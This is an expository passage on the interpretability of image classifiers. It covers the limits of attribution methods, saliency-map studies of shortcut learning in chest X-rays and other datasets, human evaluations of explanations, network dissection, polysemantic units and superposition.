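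Suppose two models each have a single feature x. Model A outputs x/2. Model B outputs x up to x = 1.5 and 3 − x after that. Both models output 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at x = 2, so both methods, being complete, give x a contribution of 1 in each model. But if x rises from 2 to 2.1, model A's output rises to 1.05 and model B's falls to 0.9. The contribution doesn't reflect this difference. A contribution of zero can be just as misleading. If a model's output rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at x = 1 and returns to 0 at x = 2, the contribution at x = 2 is zero, even though the output is changing steeply there.

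The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the contribution the method would compute from that feature's function alone. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for any behaviour near the image and any contribution, adjusting the function between the image and the baseline can produce a model that has both. So no rule for guessing the model's behaviour from the contributions can guarantee a better balance of false alarms and misses than a coin toss.

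The result requires a family of models flexible enough to include such functions, and a baseline that isn't too close to the image. It doesn't apply to linear models, for which both methods give the right answer. It is also a worst-case result, so it proves that misleading models exist but not that ordinary training produces them.

Bilodeau and colleagues experimented with trained networks on eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They trained ten networks on each dataset and tested them on 20 examples. They changed one feature at a time, by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and measured whether raising it increased the output and whether the output was sensitive to it. For images, each feature was a single pixel, and they sampled ten pixels.

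Integrated gradients and SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and the plain gradient did much better on some of the tables, but on the images every method was close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that networks trained on tables may be simpler, which would make the gradient at one point a better guide to how the model behaves nearby. They also prove that the gradient is reliable for small enough changes, but 10% of a pixel's range is evidently too large for these image networks.

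They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing it directly. To find out whether a network relies on a watermark in an X-ray, a researcher can change the watermark's pixels and run the network again. In their example, with a ten-pixel watermark and a known limit on how fast the output can change, about 20,000 runs would detect a dependence of the chosen size more than 90% of the time, without false alarms. But the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so this method works for checking a specific suspicion but not for searching a whole photograph.

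### Changing the network, the gradient or the definition

Some researchers try to get better gradients by training the network differently. In adversarial training, engineers make small changes to the training images, chosen to increase the network's error as much as possible, and train the network to give the right answer anyway. The resulting networks tend to have gradients that follow the shape of the object more closely and look less like static.

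A linear model suggests one reason why adversarial training makes the gradient map more legible. If an opponent can change every pixel by up to 0.1, the score can fall by 0.1 times the sum of the absolute weights. Training against such changes works much like a lasso penalty and discourages weights that add little accuracy, including some that only cancel noise. But the more legible map belongs to the newly trained network and doesn't explain the one people were using before.

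*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) changes how the gradient is calculated but leaves the network's predictions unchanged. It treats a deep network as a linear model whose weights depend on the image. In a ReLU network, these weights are the ordinary gradient, and a unit whose sum is just below zero contributes nothing to them. The paper's method lets part of the signal through such a unit when calculating the gradient. In the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), the unit's sum at x = 2 is −1, so the ordinary gradient gives x a weight of 0. One version of the method would let 16% of the signal through, giving x a weight of 0.16.

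The softened gradient did better than the ordinary one in 46 of 60 comparisons on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, across three networks, four procedures and five measures of quality. However, one of the measures gives higher scores to maps that highlight the right part of the image, even if the network relies on a different part. The softened weights also differ from the ones the network applied to the photograph.

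In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) question the requirements behind earlier attribution methods. They prove that for a smooth model, any method that is complete and linear, and assigns zero to features that have no effect, must equal the gradient times the input's difference from the baseline, plus a remainder. The remainder is zero for a linear model. They suggest that the problems of gradient times input, such as its resemblance to an edge detector, may therefore affect all of these methods. Their upper bound on the remainder grows with the model's curvature and the number of features, so it may be too loose to be useful for a photograph with thousands of pixels.

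Their alternative drops completeness. It first assigns each feature a contribution in simple models that output 1 inside a box of feature values and 0 outside it. Sums of these models can approximate any continuous model, so these assignments determine the contributions for continuous models too. With one natural choice of assignments, a feature's contribution is the model's average output when that feature keeps its value and the others take every possible value. For the contrast detector with pixels of 0.8 and 0.3, the contributions are 0.34 and 0.29. Both pixels get credit, and the method doesn't need a baseline.

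Other choices for the boxes reproduce several existing methods, so the new framework doesn't determine which method to use. The averaging is also harder to justify for photographs than for two pixels. If every other pixel can take any value, almost all images in the average look like static, and the network has never trained on anything like them.

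## Chest X-rays and captioned taxis, and what pixel maps tell people

Doctors found the asthma problem because a program printed a rule they could read. Deep networks can now detect pneumonia directly from the pixels of a chest X-ray, and they can learn wrong rules too. A saliency map is their nearest equivalent to a list of coefficients, so it matters whether people can find a wrong rule by looking at the map.

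### Which hospital took the X-ray

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems for *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018).

| Source | X-rays | Share with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 112,120 | 1.2% |
| Mount Sinai Hospital | 42,396 | 34.2% |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 1.0% |

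A network trained on images from the NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from these two hospitals, but only 0.815 on patients from Indiana. The Indiana figure is imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays from there showed pneumonia.

Even the 0.931 was misleading, because the same network scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone. The combined score can be higher than both because the AUC compares pairs of patients, one with the disease and one without. More than 90% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other X-rays came from the NIH. A rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient therefore got most pairs right, with an AUC of 0.861.

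The images contained enough information for a network to do the same. Zech and colleagues trained one to identify the hospital, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH images, 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of the Indiana images.

They then varied how strongly the hospital predicted the disease. Each training set had 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH, and 5% of the 20,000 had pneumonia. When the pneumonia rate was 5% at both hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the score rose to 0.899 on new patients from those hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

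A table of named features would have made this easy to spot. Given the rates in the full data, a logistic regression with "Mount Sinai rather than NIH" as its only feature would have an odds ratio of (0.342/0.658)/(0.012/0.988), or about 43, and a coefficient of about 3.8. Any doctor could see from the table that the model used the hospital as evidence of disease. The network had almost 7 million weights, and none of them was labelled "hospital". Zech and colleagues note that medical guidelines recommend reporting every feature and coefficient, and they consider this incompatible with deep learning.

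Some of the 46 facts in the 1990s pneumonia table also came from chest X-rays, such as whether the patient had pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). A radiologist had looked at the image and recorded a yes or no for the finding, leaving out details such as the make of the scanner. The logistic regression could have a meaningful coefficient for pleural effusion because a person had already turned the pixels into a concept.

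Zech and colleagues also made heat maps for the network they had trained to identify the hospital. Some of them highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. The maps exposed a visible artefact, although the researchers already knew from the network's task what kind of clue to look for.

Covering the token wouldn't have solved the problem. The maps divided each X-ray into 49 regions, and in a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The team suspected that this was due to subtle differences in how hospitals take, process and compress their images.

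The researchers noticed another clue only when they looked through the images. Mount Sinai's emergency department used a different make of portable scanner from the wards, and its images were stored with black and white reversed. A network could tell the two departments' images apart without error, and their pneumonia rates differed (32.8% and 41.1%).

### Radiologists' outlines

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) tested how well maps from seven methods show the location of ten findings. Two radiologists outlined each finding, and the researchers compared the maps with these outlines. To measure how closely experts agree, they also compared outlines from a separate group of radiologists with the first set.

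The best method overall was Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to combine the activations of a late layer into a coarse heat map. Its overlap with the first outlines was on average 27% lower than the second group's. Grad-CAM did 29% worse on a more lenient test, which checked only whether the brightest point of the map fell inside the outline. It did especially badly on findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places. For lung lesions, its overlap was 76% lower than the radiologists'. But for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, its overlap was 56% higher.

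The result for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, is harder to interpret. The network detected them very well, with an AUC of 0.969, yet the brightest point of the map was on the device only 36% of the time. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the map was wrong or the network recognised these patients from something else in the image. If the network did use something else, an accurate map should miss the device. Agreement with radiologists therefore shows whether a map can help someone find a disease, but not whether it correctly explains the network.

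### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

A hospital that buys a network usually doesn't know which shortcuts the network has learned. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) recreated this situation with shortcuts they had planted. In one task, a network estimated how mature a patient's bones were from a hand X-ray. The researchers added a hospital tag reading "MGH" to the training images of every patient who hadn't reached puberty. In other versions, the shortcut was a striped pattern or a blurred background. They repeated the experiment with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

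They counted a network as faulty if adding the shortcut to other images changed its answer to the matching class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

On hand X-rays with the tag, the faulty network's gradient maps scored 0.65 for similarity to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, where 1 means identical. The normal network ignored the tag, but its maps still scored 0.56. On the dog photographs, the normal network's maps scored slightly higher than the faulty network's, at 0.76 compared with 0.71. A highlighted tag was therefore poor evidence that a network relied on it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

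This may be because maps highlight whatever stands out in a picture. Saliency maps had their best-known success in a 2019 study, where they highlighted a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses. The same researchers introduced SpRAy, which sorts the maps of many images into clusters. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that each cluster can reveal a different strategy the network has learned, so a person needn't suspect a particular shortcut in advance.

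Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, re-examined the watermark finding with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They trained networks on three versions of the data. The first had a watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, the second had it on half of each, and the third had none. The AUC of networks trained on the first version fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test images where the watermark no longer predicted the animal, so these networks had clearly used it.

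All five map-making methods highlighted the watermark whichever version the network had trained on, even if it had never seen a watermark. Whether the test image had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in how much importance the maps gave to that area, while the choice of training data explained at most 3%. An edge detector, which doesn't use the network, produced similar pictures. If this holds more widely, a cluster of maps with bright watermarks may show only that some of the photographs have watermarks. Clark and colleagues ignored whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, so maps that include this information might separate the networks better.

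A shortcut can also cause errors when it is missing from the image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to recognise sheep by an artificial patch in the training images. It often mistook sheep without the patch for cows, and Grad-CAM couldn't highlight the patch in those images because it wasn't there. Zech and colleagues describe a similar danger with collapsed lungs, which doctors treat with chest tubes. A network may learn to look for the tube and miss patients who haven't been treated yet.

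Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and only some of them were warned about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
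|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The maps helped somewhat. Without a warning, people who saw them gave the faulty model a median rating of 3, while those who saw only its predictions gave it a 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so the people who saw maps were less sure of the model but didn't reject it. A warning didn't change the median ratings from people who saw maps, which were 4 for the normal model and 3 for the faulty one. Only people who had been warned and saw scores for named concepts clearly rejected the faulty model.

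In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that maps may contain more information than people can see. For each of three shortcuts, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal networks on pictures of simple shapes. They trained another program to judge from a single map whether the network behind it was faulty. On maps from networks it hadn't seen, the program was right 80% of the time when the shortcut was a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise across the whole image, compared with 50% for guessing.

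This shows that the maps of faulty and normal networks do differ. The program learned the difference from 140 networks whose faults were already known, but a hospital has one network and no such examples to learn from. Cardozo and colleagues agree that people often can't see the difference and call for new techniques to extract it.

### Taxis, cucumbers and zebras

In an earlier experiment, Kim and colleagues asked people to make a simpler choice. They collected photographs of taxis, cucumbers and zebras and wrote a caption at the bottom of each. A network could learn to recognise either the object or the caption.

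The researchers trained four networks, each with a different level of noise in the captions. With no noise, every taxi had the caption "cab". At 30%, each picture had a 30% chance of getting a random word, such as "rabbit", instead of its correct caption. At 100%, every picture got a random word.

Each network was tested on photographs without captions, where its accuracy would drop if it had relied on the captions. For taxis, accuracy stayed high at every noise level, so all four networks seemed to rely more on the photograph. For cucumbers, accuracy rose with the noise level, which suggests that networks trained with reliable captions had relied on them more.

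Kim and colleagues call this an approximate ground truth. A network that recognises taxis well without captions might still use a caption when there is one. Even so, the test measures the network's behaviour and doesn't depend on any map.

They then recruited 50 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person judged a network trained with either 0% or 100% noise and completed six tasks, one for each combination of three objects and two types of map. The maps came from integrated gradients and from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many slightly noisy copies of an image. In each task, the person saw four photographs with their maps and rated how important the image and the caption were to the network, on separate ten-point scales. They also rated their own confidence on a five-point scale.

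People could tell from the maps whether the photograph or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In more than half of the conditions, they either saw no significant difference or picked the wrong one. For taxis, they thought the network trained with perfect captions relied more on the caption, although the test had indicated the photograph. They saw no difference for the network trained with 100% noise.

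People were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one type of map gave the right impression, the other didn't, so someone checking a real network couldn't know which to believe.

The participants weren't specialists, and they judged only two networks. But the task was much easier than finding an unknown shortcut, because they knew the answer was either the image or the caption, and they could see both. If the network had been a logistic regression with two features on the same scale, "looks like a taxi" and "caption says cab", they could have answered by comparing the two coefficients.

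### Where maps have helped

Maps work better when a person knows exactly where to look. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network trained on images in which a single class had a marker in one corner. The network was right on 98% of marked images and 63% of clean ones. On marked images, the brightest point fell in that corner in 96% of gradient maps and 100% of Grad-CAM maps. This rarely happened with a network trained without the marker, so the maps distinguished the faulty network from a normal one.

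Grad-CAM also highlighted the corner in 92% of the clean images, although nothing was there. A missing cue can therefore still affect the map if it always appeared in the same place during training. The textbook concludes that maps can expose a shortcut, but "only if you know to check".

Some clinical results are encouraging too. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists examined 912 images for lung cancer. With Grad-CAM maps, their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% and they read about 25% faster. But they had already read every image once without a map, so the second look may explain part of the gain. The maps also showed where the network had detected possible cancer, and the study compared them only with unaided reading.

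A study of 35 neurosurgeons measured these two kinds of help separately. They read 25 brain scans unaided, then with the network's prediction, and then with a SmoothGrad map as well, according to the 2026 systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided and 87.7% with the prediction. Adding the map raised it to 88.5%, but this further increase wasn't statistically significant.

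Doctors who review maps can also catch visible artefacts. For *PulmoX-Net*, a network that sorts chest X-rays into nine categories, clinicians reviewed 100 maps of correctly classified images. They judged that 93% were focused at least partly on the lungs or chest, but in 9% they saw signs that the network had focused on an artefact. Those cases deserve investigation, although the watermark experiment shows that an artefact can be bright on the map without affecting the answer much.

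Some studies measure trust instead of accuracy. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision whether a map gave them enough information and whether it made them trust the network's classification. High ratings don't show that the trust is deserved, since people in the captions experiment were often confident and wrong.

### The place and the property

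Even an accurate map gives only a location. Suppose two networks use the metal token in the corner of an X-ray. Network A responds to any bright metal there, while network B responds only to the letter R on the token. These are their invented scores:

| Corner of the X-ray | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Bright token with an R | 1 | 1 |
| Token hidden | 0 | 0 |
| Bright token with an L | 1 | 0 |

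Hiding parts of the first image would produce the same map for both networks, because hiding the token lowers each score from 1 to 0. Someone has to think of trying a token with an L to tell the networks apart. A person can use the map to decide where to experiment, but still has to guess which property matters and test it. A coefficient labelled "right-side marker" would identify the property directly.

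Some properties of an image have no particular location. A hospital's image compression affects the whole X-ray, so a map that highlighted every pixel could be accurate, yet a doctor could learn nothing from it. A blurred background has a location, but a map that highlights it doesn't show whether the network responds to the blur, the colour or the grass.

The meaning of a map also depends on the alternative the viewer has in mind. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a map that highlights a husky's fur. The fur's texture may help distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu but be irrelevant to why the animal is a dog and not a cat. A viewer who isn't told which comparison the map is meant to explain may assume the wrong one.

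In *SketchXplain*, Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) try to show the property missing from a pixel map by turning the explanation into a line drawing that emphasises features such as a raised eyebrow. In their user studies, people interpreted these sketches faster than saliency maps. But a separate process optimises the drawing to match the photograph and the predicted label, so a clear sketch doesn't necessarily show how the network reached its answer.

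*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) instead attaches names such as "yellow beak" to the highlighted regions. When 58 people were asked to match a highlighted region to one of five candidate concepts, they chose correctly 72% of the time with this method, compared with 58% and 34% for two earlier ways of finding concepts. This shows that people can recognise the concepts, but participants weren't asked to find a fault in the network.

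## A network unit that responds to both cats and cars

A coefficient on a pixel explains little because no pixel stands for anything a person can name. But the last layer of an image network doesn't read pixels. It takes in the activations of the layer before it and, in a typical classifier, turns them into probabilities with the formula

p = softmax(Wh + b)

Here h is the list of activations, W is a table with a row of weights for each label, and b is a list with an intercept for each label. This is the same formula used to classify the handwritten digits, with units in place of pixels, so the last layer of a typical image classifier is a logistic regression. In ResNet-50, a widely used network, this layer has 2,048 units as features and 1,000 labels, so it has about two million coefficients.

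Unlike a gradient, the last layer's coefficients are the same for every photograph. In ResNet-50, each activation is an average over all positions in the image, so moving a zebra slightly to one side changes the activations much less than it changes the pixels. Reading coefficients as an explanation requires each feature to have a fixed weight and to mean something. The last layer meets the first condition, but whether it meets the second depends on what each unit responds to.

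*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) gives an example of such an explanation. The researchers trained a linear classifier on a network's units to recognise what people in photographs were doing. For each photograph, they ranked the units by weight times activation, the same product people use to explain one patient's risk. For one photograph classified as "gardening", the top units were those the researchers had labelled person, arm, plate and potted plant. The classifier mislabelled another gardening photograph as "cutting vegetables", apparently because a table unit had responded to the ground. These explanations are easy to follow if the unit labels are right.

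### Cat faces, cat legs and car fronts

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, so no single label fits it. It is unit 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, an image network also called GoogLeNet.

Researchers usually examine a unit by collecting the photographs that activate it most strongly and by synthesising an image, adjusting pixels step by step to raise the activation. The photographs show what activates the unit in practice. Everything in the synthetic image is there because it made the unit respond more, so the image is evidence of what causes the unit to respond. However, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that a finite collection may contain only images that activate a unit weakly, and that synthetic images can look unlike any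 real photograph.

The synthetic images for unit 55 contain the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts. This is evidence against the unit responding to something cats and cars have in common, such as a pair of round, shiny shapes, and Olah and colleagues found no subtle shared feature. They call such a unit polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things.

The researchers don't think most units are like this. After studying units for thousands of hours, they believe the typical one is understandable. Their best evidence comes from units in an early layer that respond to curves. These units responded to artificial curves at the expected angle but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. When the researchers rotated a photograph, one curve unit gradually stopped responding and the unit for the next angle started. The researchers could also read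 a method for detecting curves from the weights. When they set a new unit's weights by hand to follow that method, it behaved much like the original.

Unit 55 is in layer 4e, which is not the last layer, so its outgoing weights connect to later units rather than directly to labels. But suppose a similar unit did connect directly to the "tabby cat" label, with a weight of 0.8. If a cat's face and the front of a car each raise the unit's activation to 5, either one adds 4 to the cat score. A reader can't tell from the positive weight alone whether cats or cars are raising the score.

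The weight also would not show that the classifier confuses cats with cars, because other units can correct for the ambiguity. A second unit that responds only to cars could have a negative weight for "tabby cat" that cancels the first unit's response to cars, just as the bank's model used a negative weight to remove the payday effect from an applicant's balance.

The ambiguity multiplies when units inside the network connect to each other. Olah and colleagues note that if a unit with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections.

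### Matching units to a dictionary of concepts

To find out how many units do match a concept, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled a collection of images in which people had labelled the objects, parts, materials, textures and scenes, mostly pixel by pixel. A program added the colours. For each unit, they marked the positions in these images where its activation was in the top 0.5%. They then compared the marked area with the area of every labelled concept:

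score = area in both / area in either

A score of 1 means that the unit marks exactly the pixels that show the concept. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score was above 0.04. This threshold is lenient, because two areas of the same size need to share only about 8% of their pixels to pass. Changing the threshold changed the number of detectors, but the ranking of the networks stayed much the same.

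People also checked the program's labels for AlexNet, an early image network that the researchers had trained to recognise places. People found 194 of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer interpretable. (Each unit in a convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image.) For these 194 units, people accepted 71% of the program's labels and 91% of the labels that other people had written. So the program gave about 138 of the 256 units, a little over half, a label that people accepted.

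Even a good label can be incomplete. Bau and colleagues recorded only the best match for each unit, so a unit that responds to both cats and cars could be counted as a cat detector. The label also describes only the strongest half a percent of a unit's responses, while a coefficient multiplies all of them. The longer 2017 paper describes two units that matched paintings and horses. With a looser threshold, both were generally sensitive to the colour brown.

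*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) later used this approach to argue that units show how a classifier breaks a type of scene down into visual concepts. It acknowledges that the approach relies on interpretable units emerging during training.

### Are units better than random directions?

If units really have meanings, mixing them together should destroy those meanings. An earlier experiment had suggested that mixing makes no difference.

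In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues looked at the images that most strongly activated single units. Then they gave every unit in the layer a random weight, added up the weighted activations, and looked at the images with the highest totals. A set of weights like this is called a direction, because the layer's activations can be treated as a point in a space with one axis for each unit. A single unit is the direction along its own axis.

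For handwritten digits, the top images for a single unit shared features such as a round lower stroke, and the top images for a random direction also had a stroke or loop in common. The results on AlexNet were similar, and Szegedy and colleagues concluded that meaning lies in the whole space of activations rather than in individual units. But they judged the images by eye and showed only examples, without counting how often the top images for each kind of direction shared a recognizable feature.

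Bau and colleagues counted the different concepts that matched an axis of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. When they rotated the layer's 256 axes at random, which replaced each unit with a mixture of all the units, the count fell by 80%.

Rotation loses no information, as an example with two units shows. Let h1 respond to dogs and h2 to cars, and replace them with

r1 = 0.71 h1 + 0.71 h2

r2 = 0.71 h2 − 0.71 h1

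A label that had weights of 1 and 0 on the original units now has weights of 0.71 and −0.71 on the mixtures, and every prediction stays the same. The longer paper tested this on a whole network by retraining the layers above the rotated one. Accuracy was 51.7% with rotation and 51.9% without it. A network can therefore work about as well whether or not its individual units mean anything to a person, so its accuracy is no evidence that they do.

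The two experiments may disagree because a direction can look more consistent than it is when judged only by the images that produce its strongest responses. Szegedy and colleagues looked only at those images. The longer paper found mixtures of units whose top images nearly all seemed to show heads, but which matched heads less well than a single unit did over the whole collection.

The choice of layer may matter too. Bau and colleagues studied a convolutional layer, but AlexNet has two more layers between it and the output. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) found that units in two such layers tend to respond to a variety of concepts. One unit's synthetic image combined a yellow dog with a bathtub. The final logistic regression takes its inputs from the second of these layers, so in a network of this kind, the coefficients that are easiest to look up may belong to some of the units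 that are hardest to name.

Neuroscientists have had a similar argument about the brain. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) contrasts the theory of the "grandmother cell", a nerve cell that responds to only one complex thing, with the theory that cells represent information together.

### Larger networks and learned dictionaries

AlexNet and InceptionV1 are old and small by current standards. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether progress since then had made units more readable. The study sampled 767 units from nine networks with 6.8 million to 89 million weights, trained on one million to 400 million images.

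Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers, of which about 76,000 passed the quality checks. With real photographs as the examples, people were right about 80% of the time for every network, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy was no higher for any other network than for GoogLeNet, the oldest of the nine.

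Even the 80% figure overstates how readable the units are. The two new images were chosen from those that produced the strongest and weakest responses in a large collection. When Zimmermann and colleagues chose slightly less extreme images for two of the networks, accuracy dropped sharply. A person could also pass the test on a unit that responds to cats and cars without finding a single meaning for it, because if the examples include both, any new image of a car is easy to choose.

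Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found another flaw. They replaced the nine strongly activating images with images from the middle of the range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. People should then have been right half the time, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a newer kind of network, ViT-B/32, because they could still use the weakly activating images to rule out an answer. ResNet-50 scored slightly higher in the original study, 83% to 80%, but ViT-B/32 does better relative to these baselines.

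For their own comparison, Colin and colleagues studied features from a sparse autoencoder instead of single units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a layer's activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. In one experiment, people saw examples of a dictionary feature and clicked where they expected to find it in a new image. On a scale where 50 is chance, the median score was 86 for a network trained to label images, while four newer general-purpose networks of similar size scored between 71 and 80. People were most confident when describing the features of DINOv2, even though it had the lowest clicking score and their descriptions of its features agreed least. Switching from units to dictionary features therefore doesn't guarantee that people will understand the features or notice when they have misunderstood them.

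*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026; first released in 2024) compared 100 random units with 100 random dictionary features from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, wrote an explanation of each and then used it to predict activations on new text. These predictions were significantly more accurate on average for the dictionary features. The researchers also read through 50 of each and found that the units typically responded in several unrelated contexts. This supports the idea that single units are the wrong place to look for meanings, though results on text may not hold for photographs.

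### Three properties in two units

Olah and colleagues hypothesize that some units have several meanings because of superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has units by giving each property its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Researchers in this field call these properties "features", although they are not inputs like a pixel or a patient's age.

Two units are enough to show how this works. Suppose a layer has to represent three properties, the presence of a cat (f1), a car (f2) and a piano (f3). With only two axes, they can't all have one to themselves. But three directions fit evenly around a circle, 120 degrees apart:

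cat: (1, 0)

car: (−1/2, 0.87)

piano: (−1/2, −0.87)

The layer's activations are the sum of the directions of whatever is present, so the units read

first unit = f1 − f2/2 − f3/2

second unit = 0.87 f2 − 0.87 f3

For simplicity, these units can have negative activations. To recover a property, the next layer multiplies each of the two activations by the corresponding number in that property's direction, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero.

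| In the photograph | First unit | Second unit | Recovered cat, car, piano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Cat and car | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

If a photograph has only one of the three properties, the next layer can recover it exactly. If it has two, each is recovered at half strength. If it has all three, they cancel out, and the next layer receives the same input as it would for a photograph with none of them.

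Cats raise the first unit's activation, while cars and pianos lower it by equal amounts. Rotating the whole arrangement by 30 degrees makes the second unit's activation f1/2 + f2/2 − f3, so it responds equally to cats and cars, like the unit in InceptionV1. No rotation can give each of three properties its own unit when there are only two units, though one could do so for two properties at right angles.

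Whether the packing is worthwhile depends on how often the properties appear together. Suppose each is present in a share p of photographs, independently of the others. Exactly two properties appear together with probability 3p²(1−p), and the squared errors add up to 0.5. All three appear with probability p³, and the squared errors add up to 3. The average error is therefore 1.5p² + 1.5p³. If the network instead gives the cat and the car a unit each and drops the piano, its best option for the piano is to output p every time, with an average squared error of p(1−p).

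Packing has the smaller error whenever p is below one third. If each property is in 5% of photographs, the average error is about 0.004 with packing and 0.048 without it. If each is in half of them, the average error is 0.56 with packing and 0.25 without it. Packing causes no error for properties that never appear together, however common they are.

A space with n axes has only n directions at right angles to each other, but Olah and colleagues note that the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Any two of these directions overlap only slightly, so they interfere little with each other. A real layer of hundreds or thousands of units could therefore represent many more properties than it has units.

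### What the hypothesis leaves open

Olah and colleagues found a case in InceptionV1 that fits this account. One unit in a middle layer detects cars by responding to wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. The next layer has no such unit and instead spreads information about cars over several units that mainly detect parts of dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs, so the mixing can't be due to a failure to tell them apart. Dogs and cars rarely fill the same part of a photograph, and sharing units causes the least interference between features that rarely occur together.

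A unit with several meanings doesn't prove superposition. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, still class superposition as a hypothesis for large language models. They cite work from 2024 showing that units can acquire several meanings even when there are enough units for each property to have its own. The success of learned dictionaries doesn't settle the question either, because these methods can find interpretable features in a network without superposition.

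Evidence from wider layers is mixed. If units respond to several concepts because a layer has too few units, adding units should help. Bau and colleagues tripled the number of units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 and found many more concept detectors, with almost the same accuracy. Using 1,024 or 2,048 units brought no significant further increase. They suggest that AlexNet may have reached the limit of what it can separate, or that recognising places may not need more concepts. Zimmermann and colleagues also thought that larger networks might pack fewer properties into each unit, but found their units no easier to interpret, possibly because larger networks represent more properties.

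Researchers also disagree about whether networks represent every property as a direction. Barez and colleagues consider this a useful approximation in some settings, but list counterexamples in which a network represents a property as a more complicated shape. A table with one coefficient per direction would leave out such properties.

Even a unit with one consistent meaning may lack a name. Network Dissection can't find a concept that is missing from its collection, and the longer paper gives "the corner of a room" as an example. Olah and colleagues were at first puzzled by units that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. They later worked out that this contrast helps find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. There is no ordinary word for this contrast, but a person can understand it once it is explained.

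Other concepts may be impossible to explain. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable piece of information, whether or not people can describe it, and note that researchers have mostly studied the describable ones. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) reports concepts that are hard to describe even in a language model trained to have readable units. Most of the signals that its units combine were selective detectors, but only about half had an output that translated into a recognisable category of words. Those that didn't were mostly abstract, and the model spread abstract concepts over many units.

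## Zebras and stripes, and measuring the importance of a concept

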